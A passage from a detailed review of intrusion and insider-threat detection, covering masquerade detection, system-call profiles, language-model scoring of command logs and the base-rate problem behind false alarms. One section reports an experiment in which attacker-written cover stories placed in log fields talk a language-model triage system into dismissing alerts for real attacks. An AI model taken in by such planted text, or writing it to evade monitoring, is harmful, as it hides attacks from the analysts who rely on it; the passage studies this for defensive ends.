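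This seems backwards, since a command that nobody has run before ought to look suspicious. The explanation lies in how the classifier handles zero counts. Suppose it adds 0.01 to every count so that no probability is exactly zero, and suppose there are 1,000 possible commands. The owner's profile contains 5,000 training commands and the profile of the other 49 users contains 245,000. A command that nobody has run then gets these two probabilities:

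$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{owner}) = \frac{0.01}{5{,}010}, \qquad P(\text{new}\mid\text{others}) = \frac{0.01}{245{,}010}$$

A completely new command is 49 times more probable for the owner than for the other users, simply because the owner's history is shorter. Each one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the owner by 49, and ten of them easily outweigh everything else in the block. A command that is new to the owner but makes up one in 1,000 of the other users' commands shifts the odds towards a masquerader by a factor of about 500.

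The uniqueness score and naive Bayes thus rate the same event in opposite ways. An intruder who brings a private toolkit gets a very high uniqueness score but looks very innocent under naive Bayes. The same is true of an administrator who installs new database tools. Part of the low false-alarm rate of naive Bayes may therefore come from a numerical accident that keeps it from flagging new administrative work, although nobody seems to have checked how much.

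A simple second check, which flags blocks with a large share of new commands, fixed the weakness. On a working system, it would also flag an administrator's use of new tools. This drawback doesn't appear in an experiment where every inserted block counts as an "attack".

Ben Salem and Stolfo tried to avoid the problem by replacing each command with one of 14 categories, such as "file system", "process management" or "information gathering". Someone who switches to a different C compiler then stays in the "applications" category and should not raise an alarm. This is one of the few ideas in this line of work that directly address legitimate new behavior. It helps less with home-made scripts, which go into a category called "unknown".

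Their experiments on the Schonlau data used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the owner's activity without examples from other people. With command frequencies and default settings, it flagged 98.7% of masquerade blocks and 66.5% of the owners' blocks. Categories reduced these rates to 94.8% and 60.7%, which removed some false alarms with little loss of detection, but the detector still flagged most legitimate work. An alarm multiplies the odds of a masquerader by less than 1.6.

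### Volunteers with instructions to steal

Ben Salem and Stolfo recruited people to act as thieves so that their data would better reflect intent. They explain in *Data Collection and Analysis for Masquerade Attack Detection* that worries about liability and market value add to the shortage of real examples.

Thirty-four computer science students installed monitoring software on their own Windows PCs, and it recorded an average of five days of normal activity per student. Another 14 computer science students volunteered as masqueraders. Each had 15 minutes with an unfamiliar file system containing patent applications, personal information and account credentials. The instructions described a person with money troubles and a grudge against the computer's owner, a colleague who had received an undeserved promotion. The task was to find anything they could use for financial gain.

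Ben Salem and Stolfo expected thieves to search more widely than owners, who know roughly where their files are and can target their searches. Their detector counted searches, other actions, actions started by the user, window changes and new processes in each ten-second period. A one-class support vector machine learned each owner's normal values from the first 75% of that owner's data.

With these five features, the detector flagged 86.2% of the masqueraders' periods and 12.6% of the owners'. Ben Salem and Stolfo then added the total number of running processes and the number of open document editors. Detection rose to 100% and false alarms fell to 0.1%.

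The large improvement from two background measurements may have come partly from the detector learning to recognise a different machine. The volunteers all worked on one prepared file system, while the owners worked on their own PCs, and the number of running processes depends heavily on the computer and what is installed on it. Recognising the machine would not help catch a thief who uses the owner's own computer. Ben Salem and Stolfo limit their claim to masqueraders who log in and start a new session. The 86.2% and 12.6% are probably the safer guide to what search behaviour contributes.

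They calculated the 1.4% false-alarm rate in their abstract rather than measuring it. To compare their detector with the earlier ones, they assumed that a user types a command every 20 seconds, so a block of 100 commands takes about half an hour, or 180 ten-second periods. They counted the half-hour as abnormal if at least two of those periods were. If each period has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, at least two false alarms occur in 1.4% of half-hours.

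False alarms on command logs tend to cluster. If they always came in threes, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per ten-second period would affect about 6% of half-hours. Even if only 1.4% of half-hours had false alarms and every masquerade were detected, only about 1 alarm in 140 would be correct if one half-hour in 10,000 contained a masquerade. Ben Salem and Stolfo calculate that a 0.1% rate every ten seconds produces more than 60 false alarms per week on each computer, assuming round-the-clock use.

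The volunteers had something like intent, which sets this experiment apart from all those that used transplanted commands. But the detector measured unfamiliarity with a file system. An administrator who has just taken over a colleague's server also searches widely, as does someone repairing an unfamiliar machine. The study included no such people, so it could not show whether a thief searches differently from an honest person who is new to the system.

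Ben Salem and Stolfo propose combining the search score with decoy files, which the owner knows to leave alone and a thief is likely to open. If the owner opens one by accident, the normal search pattern around it should show that it was a mistake. The combination adds evidence about what the person was looking for, which command frequencies did not provide. The method would still need a way to tell the new administrator where the decoys are.

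## System-call traces from the laboratory and from live machines

People's changing habits caused much of the trouble in the masquerade experiments. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji avoided this in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998) by profiling programs instead of users. Their profile was the list of short call sequences described earlier, each ten calls long.

### Why programs are easier to profile

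They chose *privileged* programs, which run with more rights than the person who starts them. A printing program has to write to a queue that ordinary users cannot access, so Unix lets it run as the superuser, the account with unlimited rights over the whole machine. An ordinary user who finds a bug in the program may therefore be able to take over the machine.

Privileged programs also behave more consistently than people, because a program such as `lpr` contains code for little besides queuing print jobs. Even `sendmail`, which sends and receives email and was one of the most complex privileged programs of the time, had a profile of only 1,318 windows, taking up about 9 kilobytes. Its 53 different system calls could in principle form about 10¹⁷ windows of ten calls, so the profile held roughly one in 130 trillion of them. The program's code rules out most of the others, but Hofmeyr and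 colleagues did not have to read it to build the profile.

They also distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour. A program's code for handling a full disk is legal, but they wanted to keep that behaviour out of the profile because an administrator should hear about a full disk. Their detector was therefore meant to flag trouble whether or not an attacker had caused it.

### Attacks, failed attacks and a mail loop

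In the first experiments, Hofmeyr and colleagues built the profiles from artificial use. They sent 112 made-up messages through `sendmail`, varying such things as length, sender and forwarding, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. For `ftpd`, which transfers files between machines, they used every option in the manual at least once. Such a profile gives no false alarms because everything in the script is defined as normal.

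They then ran attacks and compared the traces with the profiles. The last column of the table shows what share of the ten positions in a trace's most deviant window differ from the closest entry in the profile.

| Event | Program | Windows missing from profile | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `syslogd` attack | `sendmail` | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| `sunsendmailcp` attack | `sendmail` | 25% | 0.6 |
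| `decode` attack | `sendmail` | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| `lprcp` attack | `lpr` | 9% | 0.5 |
| `ftpd` attack | `ftpd` | 38% | 0.7 |
| Two failed attacks | `sendmail` | 22% and 33% | 0.6 |
| Mail-forwarding loop | `sendmail` | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

The `syslogd` attack stood out clearly. It makes `sendmail` log an overlong error message, which overwrites part of the running program with the attacker's code. The process then runs that code, and its system calls change. The `decode` attack produced a much weaker signal. It sends mail to an address that older installations included for unpacking encoded files, and `sendmail` delivers it more or less as designed.

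The forwarding loop involved no attacker. It occurs when one account forwards mail to a second account that forwards it back. This configuration mistake deviated about as much as the `lprcp` attack and more than the weakest run of `decode`. The score showed that `sendmail` was behaving unusually, but the score alone could not distinguish the mistake from the attack.

### Print jobs at two universities

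Hofmeyr and colleagues needed data from real use to measure false alarms, so they traced `lpr` at two universities. They recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks, and 1,234 on one machine at the University of New Mexico (UNM) over 13 weeks.

Real users produced far more variety than the script did. The scripted profile for `lpr` had 198 windows, compared with 569 at UNM and 876 at MIT. The two live profiles also differed from each other, although both sites ran the same version of the program on the same operating system. With windows of six calls, they had only 141 in common, 40% of UNM's and 29% of MIT's. Using one site's profile at the other would have caused many false alarms.

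Both profiles nevertheless detected the only attack on `lpr` the researchers knew of. Older versions of `lpr` had just 1,000 names for files in the print queue and reused them without deleting the old files. The attacker gets `lpr` to put a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) in the queue, pointing to the file they want to destroy. They then submit jobs until `lpr` reuses the link's name and writes the next document through the link, overwriting the victim's file. MIT never had more than 200 print jobs in a day, so the researchers were confident they would have noticed a thousand in quick succession while they were collecting normal data.

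Hofmeyr and colleagues repeatedly picked up to 700 MIT print jobs at random as training data and tested the resulting profile on the rest. They counted an alarm when a window of ten system calls differed from every window in the profile in at least four positions. They reported an average of 0.01 false alarms per print job, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or about two a day across the 77 machines. Training on 1,400 jobs reduced this to about one a day.

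One false alarm a day may be tolerable for a single program, but a site that suffers this attack once a year would still have about 365 false alarms for every real attack. Monitoring more programs would produce more false alarms. Hofmeyr and colleagues were more willing to tolerate missed attacks than false alarms because of how detectors combine in layered defences. If three independent detectors each miss 20% of intrusions, an intruder escapes all three only 0.8% of the time, but the detectors' false alarms add up.

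The figures also make the detector look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the threshold knowing which attack it had to catch. They were hesitant to conclude much from one program and one intrusion.

### What set off the false alarms

Unlike Schonlau and colleagues, who could not say what the owners of their accounts had been doing, Hofmeyr and colleagues investigated several of the false alarms. They found unusual circumstances behind every one, including these:

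- Someone tried to print from a machine where `/dev/printer`, the connection to the program that runs the queue, did not exist. The job probably never printed.
- Someone used the option that queues a link instead of a copy, on a file that was itself a symbolic link.
- Someone printed from a machine that other people administered and had configured very differently.
- Someone sent a job so large that `lpr` ran out of disk space for its log file.

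When the profile came from the first 700 jobs in chronological order, as it would on a working system, the remaining 2,066 jobs produced six false alarms, three from the missing connection and three from the symbolic links. Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that the three connection alarms were not really false, since a broken printer connection needs fixing. That is reasonable for an administrator who wants to know about faults, but none of the six alarms was caused by an attack.

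The symbolic links are the most instructive case because the attack also relies on them. The attack's strongest signal was a difference of four positions out of ten, so a threshold above four would have missed it. The harmless jobs had also reached four, so no setting of this score could have passed them and still caught the attack. A count of print jobs per hour would have separated the two easily.

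The separately administered machine comes closest to new administrative work. Its configuration was presumably routine for the people who ran it, and was an outlier only because the profile was built mostly from other machines. The full disk and the missing connection are a little different, because they made the program run rarely used code without anyone having decided to do something new. An administrator who moves a print queue or changes a network setup could easily cause both kinds of alarm.

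### Four models, nine data sets

Warrender and colleagues asked whether a better model would help. They tested stide, t-stide, a hidden Markov model and RIPPER, a program that learns rules for predicting the last call in a window from some of the earlier ones. For RIPPER, they counted a window as a mismatch if it broke a rule that had nearly always held in training.

| Program | What it does | Normal traces | Attack |
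|---|---|---|---|
| `lpr` at MIT | Queues print jobs | 2,703 | Symbolic link, as above |
| `lpr` at UNM | Queues print jobs | 4,298 | Symbolic link, as above |
| `named` | Looks up internet addresses | 27 | Buffer overflow |
| `xlock` | Locks the screen | 72 | Buffer overflow |
| `login` | Logs users in | 12 | Doctored copy with a back door |
| `ps` | Lists running programs | 24 | Doctored copy with a back door |
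| `inetd` | Starts network services | 3 | Tying up network connections |
| `stide` | The detector's own analysis program | 13,726 | Using up all the memory |
| `sendmail` | Handles email | 71,760 | None |

With suitable thresholds, stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each had an average detection rate of 96.9%, missing only two traces of the doctored `login`. RIPPER missed three and averaged 95.3%.

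An attack counted as detected if the signal crossed the threshold at any moment, whereas the false-alarm rate was the share of individual decisions on normal data that were wrong, with one decision per window or call. Warrender and colleagues estimate that a rate of 1 in 1,000 amounts to roughly one false alarm per trace, so a practical detector needs a much lower rate. Even 1 in 10,000 would produce some 3,600 false alarms on the `sendmail` test data, which had 57,775 traces averaging about 616 calls.

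These rates varied by orders of magnitude between programs but much less between models. `sendmail` and `lpr` at UNM had the worst rates, although their training sets were relatively large. `sendmail` is a large program that communicates with outside machines, so its traces contain more kinds of sequences. Both `lpr` data sets came from the same code, so the code cannot explain the difference between them. The UNM traces covered 15 months and the MIT traces two weeks, and Warrender and colleagues suspect that UNM's network configuration and users changed more in that time. If so, drift affects programs as well as people, though more slowly. They did not trace individual alarms to their causes, so this is weaker evidence than the four cases at MIT.

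T-stide, the variant that treats rare windows as suspicious as well as new ones, consistently did worse than the other methods. Flagging rare windows increased false alarms on system calls because, in some programs, a handful of sequences make up most of the log. One `xlock` trace, for example, consists largely of the same five calls, repeated while the program redraws the screen, so almost any other normal sequence looks rare.

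Some false alarms came from small variations on normal sequences. If a call appears once, three times and four times in a row in the training data, a detector that uses a list of windows will probably reject two in a row, whereas a hidden Markov model will probably accept it. Warrender and colleagues report that in their data such variations were always false alarms and never helped to identify an attack.

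Two of the attacks suggest how easily legitimate work could look like an intrusion. Some of the doctored programs came from a real break-in, and their traces were easy to detect because the intruder's copies were a different version from the programs they replaced. An official upgrade also replaces one version with another. The other attack uses up a machine's memory, which disturbs any program that tries to allocate more, and a legitimate job that grows too large would presumably do the same.

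Warrender and colleagues conclude that the choice of data to monitor matters more than the choice of model, and that researchers had perhaps paid too much attention to models. Their experiments directly support the point about models, since the simple list did about as well as the hidden Markov model. But they monitored every program through system calls, and did not compare system calls with command histories or any other kind of log. The claim that system calls are a particularly good choice is therefore an inference from how well all the methods did.

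### Newer sequence models

Later comparisons did not establish a best model. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* collects false-alarm rates at a detection rate of 90%. They were 13% for an extreme learning machine (a simple type of neural network), 23% for stide and 42% for a hidden Markov model. The rate was 16% for the paper's own detector, which used LSTMs (neural networks that carry forward a summary of earlier calls). The hidden Markov model did worst here, although it had been the most accurate on average in 1999. These percentages cannot be compared with the 1999 rates, which counted every window or call.

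*LIGHT-HIDS* (Gungor, Kale and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors only on normal traces from the Leipzig Intrusion Detection Data Set. It reports the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1.

| Detector | Password guessing | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT-HIDS | 0.973 | 0.766 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.942 | 0.735 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.732 |

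The score varied by about 0.2 between attacks but only by about 0.03 between detectors. Password guessing causes a long series of failed logins, which produce distinctive system calls. In SQL injection, the attacker enters a database command somewhere such as a website form, and the database runs it. Every detector did worse on this attack, possibly because databases normally run commands.

Gungor and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. They set the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the average score of normal data. If the scores follow the bell curve they assume, about 2.3% of normal sequences would trigger false alarms.

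In *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) attribute some errors to the order of calls in the log. When several processes run at once, their calls alternate unpredictably, so the sequence in a window may reflect chance timing. They regrouped the calls so that operations on the same file or connection stayed together. With a basic classifier and runs of four calls, this cut the false-alarm rate from 23.4% to 5.1% and raised the detection rate from 34% to 76%. This large improvement came from reorganising the data without changing the classifier, much as Warrender and colleagues would have expected.

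Their full system had a false-alarm rate of 0.46% per sample and missed 0.77% of attacks. Four competing methods had false-alarm rates between 0.34% and 3.31%. Precision was 98% in the test, but about a fifth of the samples in the data set were malicious. If one sample in 10,000 were malicious, about one alarm in 47 would be correct at the same error rates.

Even that estimate may be too optimistic for a machine in everyday use. The benign samples came from 15 types of common Linux activity, and the classifier learned from labelled examples of both benign and malicious behaviour, so it did not have to judge much unfamiliar legitimate work. Tao and colleagues suspect that one competitor raised more false alarms because its training data did not sufficiently cover some benign behaviour, the same problem that arose with `lpr` on the unfamiliar machine at MIT. Neither they nor Gungor and colleagues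 report any data on false alarms from a machine in everyday use. Newer models have clearly raised benchmark scores, but these two studies provide no evidence that they have solved the problem of new legitimate work.

### Ordinary calls for a bad purpose

System-call profiles work best when an attacker makes a program depart from its usual code paths. Hofmeyr and colleagues expected to miss attacks that don't cause such a departure. For example, a privileged program may create a file and restrict access to it a moment later, and an intruder may seize the file in between. If the program detects no error, it makes its usual calls. `login` also makes its usual calls when someone enters a stolen password, and these traces don't record a user who breaks a rule without running any privileged program.

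The same limit applies to the database migration, because `pg_dump` makes much the same system calls whether a thief or an administrator runs it. Recording the calls' arguments, as Tao and colleagues do, could show where the copy went, but not whether anyone had approved it.

Profiling programs also loses its main advantage when the program can do almost anything. A shell's code puts few limits on what its user does with it, and the same is true of the software that runs an AI agent. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) applied stide to agents. Stide flagged all 55 attack runs but also 58 of 60 benign ones, so an alarm raised the odds of an attack by only about 3%.

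## Language models on production command logs

A single language model can learn from the commands of thousands of users, and several companies have tried such models on their own logs. The lines and sessions with the highest anomaly scores seem to have been mostly harmless oddities and large administrative jobs, with some attacks among them. This impression comes from examples and general remarks, because as of 2026 nobody appears to have published what share of a language model's raw outliers on production command lines were attacks.

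### The lines with the highest scores

Lin and colleagues trained their model on one week of commands from a cloud service in May 2022 and tested it on three days at the end of the month. Besides the port scan and the long `mv` commands mentioned earlier, their unsupervised method also gave high scores to harmless `echo` commands that printed long strings of nonsense. They attribute the high scores of harmless lines to complex arguments and poor command-line habits, but do not say how many of the highest-scoring lines were harmless. The port scan could also be harmless, since a company's own security staff might run one to check which ports are open.

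Li and colleagues trained a model from scratch and read the 100 unaltered command lines with the highest scores among those it had wrongly flagged. The lines came from the Greenberg collection of 168 Unix users, which dates from the 1980s and so is not a modern production log. Some contained a directory or argument that had rarely or never appeared in the training data. Others had typing errors, such as `rm *.BAK *,CKP` with a comma in place of a full stop, or random text that was unlikely to recur. None of the causes they list is an attack. They take this as a sign that the model works, which is fair if the aim is to find unusual lines. But the model could also flag an administrator's work on a new project, because the project's directory would not be in the training data.

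The model's accuracy of 93.74% comes from a test in which half the lines were deliberately corrupted. Its precision of 91.7% and detection rate of 96.2% imply that it flagged about 8.7% of the uncorrupted lines. If one line in 10,000 were corrupted, about one alarm in 900 would be correct.

Liu and Buford, who work at JPMorgan Chase, used 90 days of recorded sessions from production systems. They print three sessions with high anomaly scores, and two of them look a lot like administration:

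- One contains commands to start a temporary web server in a folder of database backups, shut it down, and download a file into a folder called `dbmigration`. Liu and Buford describe it as having the potential for data theft, but the folder name suggests a database migration.
- Another runs a script called `diskwipe.sh` on a group of machines, restarts a monitoring program and changes the machines' boot settings. Liu and Buford's own notes say that the wipe was preparation for an installation.

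The apparent migration scored 1.89 standard deviations above the mean and the disk wipe 3.13. Liu and Buford report that the scores were close to normally distributed. If they were exactly normal, about 34,000 of the 1.15 million sessions would score higher than the apparent migration, or roughly 375 a day, and about 1,000 would score higher than the disk wipe, or 11 a day.

Long sessions tend to score higher, so upgrades, installations and migrations will tend to appear at the top of the list. Comparing each session only with others of similar length might reduce this effect, but Liu and Buford do not report trying it.

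They also say that the outliers included significant cases that both their tags for known attack techniques and the operations teams' existing scripts had missed. This is some evidence that outliers are worth reading, but they don't say how many such cases there were or whether any was an attack.

A high score may come from something other than the user's actions. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines a model that scores a text record of each simulated employee's day by the average surprisal of its tokens. The text includes calendar, organisational and personality fields as well as activity, so an unusual job could raise the score.

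### False alarms in a simulated company

A simulation can supply the counts that the production studies lack, because its designer knows which events are attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation produced about 415,000 events a day from 35 log sources, including 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. The detectors in the table are not language models, and the logs cover much more than shell commands, but the results compare different ways of handling outliers on the same data.

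| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms per day | Attacks found within 10 false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on hourly activity | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| New or unusually frequent behaviour | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Improbable sequences (n-grams) | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Tuned rules and behaviour scores, combined | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The simulated company suffered about 36 attacks a day. Even at that very high rate, the n-gram detector found about 21 of them among 14,000 false alarms. The combined detector did much better because, instead of raising an alarm for every outlier, it gave less weight to signals that fired often and added up the evidence about people, devices and accounts that were linked in the logs.

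A detector that gives less weight to frequent signals can miss attacks when legitimate work changes. One signal in the simulation was a program that had never run before. When employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day, this signal fired so often that the detector gave it almost no weight. False alarms did not increase, but detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

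Canale regards the simulation's positive results as best cases because every system in it keeps complete logs. On one real log of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the same methods only once found the activity of a red team (people hired to act as attackers) within the limit of ten false alarms.

### Labels from a commercial detector

Lin and colleagues responded to their harmless outliers by giving the model examples of attacks, with labels from a commercial intrusion detector that many cloud services use. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels from the language model's representation of each line. They then set the threshold so that the classifier flagged nearly everything in the test data that the commercial detector had flagged.

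The researchers also tried adjusting the language model to give labelled attacks a high reconstruction error, and scoring each line by its similarity to the nearest known attack. The middle two columns of the table cover only lines that the commercial detector had not flagged.

| Method | Precision on unflagged lines | Precision on the top 1,000 unflagged lines | Precision on all lines |
|---|---|---|---|
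| Classifier, one line at a time | 83.2% | 94.9% | 99.4% |
| Classifier, three lines at a time | not reported | 99.8% | not reported |
| Adjusted reconstruction error | 91.3% | 53.5% | 99.9% |
| Nearest known attack | 56.9% | 56.9% | 89.2% |

The 83.2% is more informative than the 99.4%. The two figures imply that the commercial detector had already flagged about 97% of the lines above the classifier's threshold. Lin and colleagues assumed that all of those lines were attacks, so the 99.4% mostly measures how well the classifier agrees with the detector that supplied its labels.

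The 83.2% depends on what counts as an attack. Lin and colleagues list `export https_proxy="socks5:*"` among the attacks that the commercial detector missed. This command sends web traffic through another machine. An intruder can use it to hide, but an employee may need the same setting to reach the internet from a company network. The commercial detector had flagged a similar line, and a classifier trained on its labels would learn to treat such settings as attacks. Some of the measured precision may therefore come from counting ordinary administration as attacks.

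Lin and colleagues also removed duplicate lines from the test data so that a few common attacks would not dominate the results. Each distinct line therefore counts once, however often it ran. Suppose the classifier flags 100 distinct lines, of which 83 are attacks that ran once and 17 are harmless lines from a scheduled job that ran 50 times. Precision is 83% by distinct line, but if every run raises an alert, only 83 of the 933 alerts, or 9%, are correct. If the attacks were the repeated lines instead, precision would be higher by alert than by distinct line. The published precision is a fair guide for a company that groups identical commands into one alert, but not for one that raises an alert each time.

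Liu and Buford used a simpler source of labels. They called a session abnormal if it contained at least three different words from a list of commands that attackers often use, and normal if it contained none. The list includes `df` (show free disk space), `hostname`, `ping`, `kill` and `sudo`, so an administrator investigating a full disk could easily produce an "abnormal" session. Liu and Buford left out the 335,322 sessions with one or two such words, which were the hardest to classify.

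With 2,048 examples of each class, their best model had a precision of 79% and a detection rate of 99%. But these figures measure how well it predicts the keyword count, which is only weak evidence that it detects attacks. Long sessions also have more chances to contain the three keywords needed for a positive label, so agreement between the labels and the anomaly scores could come partly from session length.

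### Outliers as examples of harmless work

Sophos instead used outliers as a source of unusual but harmless commands for training a separate classifier. Typical benign training data consist of common, simple commands, because those are easy to label in large numbers. A classifier trained on them tends to mistake complicated legitimate commands for attacks.

The study used January 2025 data from Sophos's own products. The full version processed about 50 million unique command lines a day, using hand-designed features such as character randomness and patterns associated with stealing passwords. A cheaper version sampled 4 million lines a day and used embeddings from Jina Embeddings V2, a model pre-trained on program code and command lines.

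In both versions, an isolation forest, PCA and a clustering method picked out the outliers. Sophos then removed near-duplicates so that many small variations of one odd command would not fill the training set. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, labelled each remaining outlier as benign or malicious, and Sophos added the benign ones to the classifier's training data. Analysts checked a week of labels by hand and found the benign labels correct almost 100% of the time.

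That is weak evidence that o3-mini can recognize attacks if nearly all the outliers were benign. If one outlier in 1,000 were malicious, a program that called every outlier benign would be right 99.9% of the time. Sophos doesn't publish what share of the outliers were malicious or what share of those o3-mini missed. Any missed attacks would teach the classifier to pass similar commands, much as an intruder's commands can corrupt a profile.

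Sophos tested the outliers with two existing training sets. The labels in the first came only from text-matching rules. The second also drew on customer investigations, customer data and sandboxes (isolated machines for running suspicious programs).

| Training data | AUC, incident test | AUC, time-split test |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources | 0.6138 | 0.9979 |
| Several sources + outliers, full version | 0.8935 | 0.9990 |
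| Several sources + outliers, cheaper version | 0.8063 | 0.9988 |
| Rules only | 0.7072 | 0.9988 |
| Rules only + outliers, full version | 0.7689 | 0.9990 |
| Rules only + outliers, cheaper version | 0.7077 | 0.9995 |

The two tests give sharply different results, probably because they contain different kinds of benign commands. The time-split test covers the three weeks after the training period, so most of its benign lines are presumably routine and easy to classify. Experts labelled the lines in the incident test, which came from security investigations and from a process that selects useful examples to label. This test probably contains many more harmless commands that look like attacks.

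A rough calculation shows how the same classifier can produce both results. An AUC of 0.6138 means a random attack outscores a random benign line only 61% of the time. Suppose that 0.5% of the benign lines in the time-split test are as difficult as those in the incident test, and that the classifier ranks every attack above all the other benign lines. The AUC on the time-split test would then be 1 − 0.005 × 0.3862, or about 0.998. But at 50 million lines a day, 0.5% is 250,000 difficult benign lines. The time-split test is also a poor guide for choosing a classifier, since the one that scored highest on it, at 0.9995, reached only 0.7077 on the incident test.

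The incident test is therefore the more useful of the two, but the improvement from 0.6138 to 0.8935 is the best of four results. Adding outliers to the rules-only data raised the AUC by 6 points with the full version and by almost nothing with the reduced version. Sophos doesn't report a comparison with the same number of ordinary benign lines added instead, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data. It says that false alarms fell significantly but gives no rates.

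Sophos is a security vendor reporting on its own system with private data, so the size of the improvement deserves some caution. Its admission that outliers worked poorly as alarms is more credible because a vendor has little to gain from it. The abstract for the Black Hat USA talk on this work, *Anomaly Detection Betrayed Us, so We Gave It a New Job* (2025), describes it as unexpected that the method's success did not depend on finding malicious commands.

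### A second model that closes alerts

A company could also let a language model read each alert and dismiss the ones it judges harmless. This is riskier than what Sophos did, because a wrong dismissal can remove an attack from the analysts' queue, whereas a wrong "benign" label in Sophos's system adds one bad training example.

Canale measured this risk in the simulated company. Before the language model read the alerts, the system raised 32.7 false alarms a day and detected 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 3.3 a day but dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, cut them to 2.7 a day but dismissed every alert for 17 of the detected attacks. Precision rose from 57% to 88% with either model, but it doesn't measure how many attacks were missed.

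Attackers could make the problem worse by describing their activity as administration. In one experiment, another model wrote text for fields that an attacker controls, such as a file path or the stated reason for a request, and tried again whenever the alert stayed open. Cover stories, such as a claim that the site's engineers had authorised a debugger for an urgent repair, worked better than direct instructions to classify the activity as benign, which rarely succeeded. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not already dismissed, 56% got past it within eight attempts. A true explanation for an emergency repair would read much the same, so the model would need to check any explanation against a record that the attacker cannot edit.

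To address this, Canale used a fixed rule to send the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and let the model dismiss the rest only when its confidence was very high. With better detection before the model, this system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision, but it dismissed 4 of 23 in a second set of simulations. Detection fell to 17% on attack types that Canale had not used to tune the system.

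### What pre-training adds and what labels add

A model learns from pre-training which commands and arguments usually go together, but it needs labels to learn which unusual commands an analyst would want to see. *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (Outrata, Polak and Kopp, 2024) has the clearest comparison of pre-training and labels, although it describes a classifier rather than an outlier detector. The classifier was built at Cisco to find obfuscated commands, which attackers rewrite to look different while doing the same thing. For instance, Windows ignores the carets in `P^o^w^e^r^S^h^e^l^l`.

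Researchers pre-trained a small model on about 40 million command lines and then trained it on labelled examples. Pre-training made the second stage more stable and improved the results, though they don't report by how much. Models larger than 4.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did no better.

The classifier's precision on the test set was 99.97%. The researchers then ran it on 24 million new commands from customers' machines and checked the flagged lines by hand. They used the results to retrain the classifier and tested it again on four more days of commands.

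| Flagged lines | First run, three days | After retraining, four days |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated and malicious | 38 | 64 |
| Obfuscated but benign | 148 | 6 |
| Not obfuscated | 583 | 21 |
| Precision | 5% | 70% |

In the first run, the classifier wrongly flagged about one in 33,000 commands on the customers' machines. This was no worse than its false-alarm rate on the test set, where it wrongly flagged 5 of 130,045 benign lines, or one in 26,000. Precision fell because 9% of the test lines were obfuscated, whereas Outrata and colleagues estimate that only about one in 300,000 real commands is. Such a fall follows from Axelsson's argument about base rates.

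*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) also reports that a classifier for malicious commands produced far more false alarms than expected on a live stream of commands from many clients, and again attributes this to the base rate.

The improvement from 5% to 70% came from retraining on about 1,700 examples, most of them labelled by hand. The number of malicious commands found per day did not fall, so the new labels apparently did not make the classifier miss many more attacks. But Outrata and colleagues checked only the lines it flagged, so nobody knows how many attacks it missed in either run.

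Google's experience was similar. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* describes a system in which deliberately broad text-matching rules select command lines and a classifier then scores them. In a comparison on a year of distinct command lines, a classifier that never received analysts' labels found 43 reverse shells and raised 107 false alarms. A version that retrained daily on the analysts' decisions found the same 43 and 10 more, with 30 false alarms, which raised precision from 29% to 64%.

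The reverse-shell detector now produces about one ticket for an analyst every two days, from logs of up to 250 billion events a day. Most of the reduction happens before the classifier runs, because the rules pass on only about 70,000 events a day. The ticket volume is low because the system looks for one kind of attack, and it does not assess commands that are merely unusual.

Pre-trained embeddings did no better than counts of short text fragments in Google's tests, but a general language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced useful training data. It wrote 20,000 labelled example commands for each kind of attack in about 20 minutes. A classifier trained on its reverse-shell examples reached an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for one trained on examples that an expert had spent several days collecting. Pre-trained knowledge of what attacks look like was evidently more useful for producing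 labelled examples than for measuring how unusual a command was.

When attacks are rare, a model that detects more of them may still raise mostly false alarms. *SENTINEL*, which also learns from labelled attacks, detects 81.8% of malicious commands at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 69.7% for BERT. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, about one in 13 of *SENTINEL*'s alarms would be correct, compared with one in 15 of BERT's. The detection rates come from a validation set, and according to the paper, performance on large companies' logs is still untested.

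Labels that get into the test by mistake can also make a detector look better than it is. When Otsu and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of AIRTAG, an earlier log detector, they found that its files still had a plus sign at the end of every malicious entry. A filter meant to remove false alarms counted these signs along with the words, and it stopped working properly without them. The same attack file names and addresses also appeared in the training and test data, so a model could do well by memorising them.

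None of these studies compares how many attacks the same outlier detector finds with and without pre-training on production commands. The evidence for labels is stronger, since Cisco and Google both measured large gains in precision from them. But labels mostly help with attacks that resemble the labelled ones. In Canale's simulation, rules tuned on 16 types of attack found 85% of attacks of those types, but only 22% of attacks of ten types added later. A company that relies on labels therefore loses some ability to catch unknown attacks, which was the original reason for looking at outliers.

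### Why organisations abandon or keep their detectors

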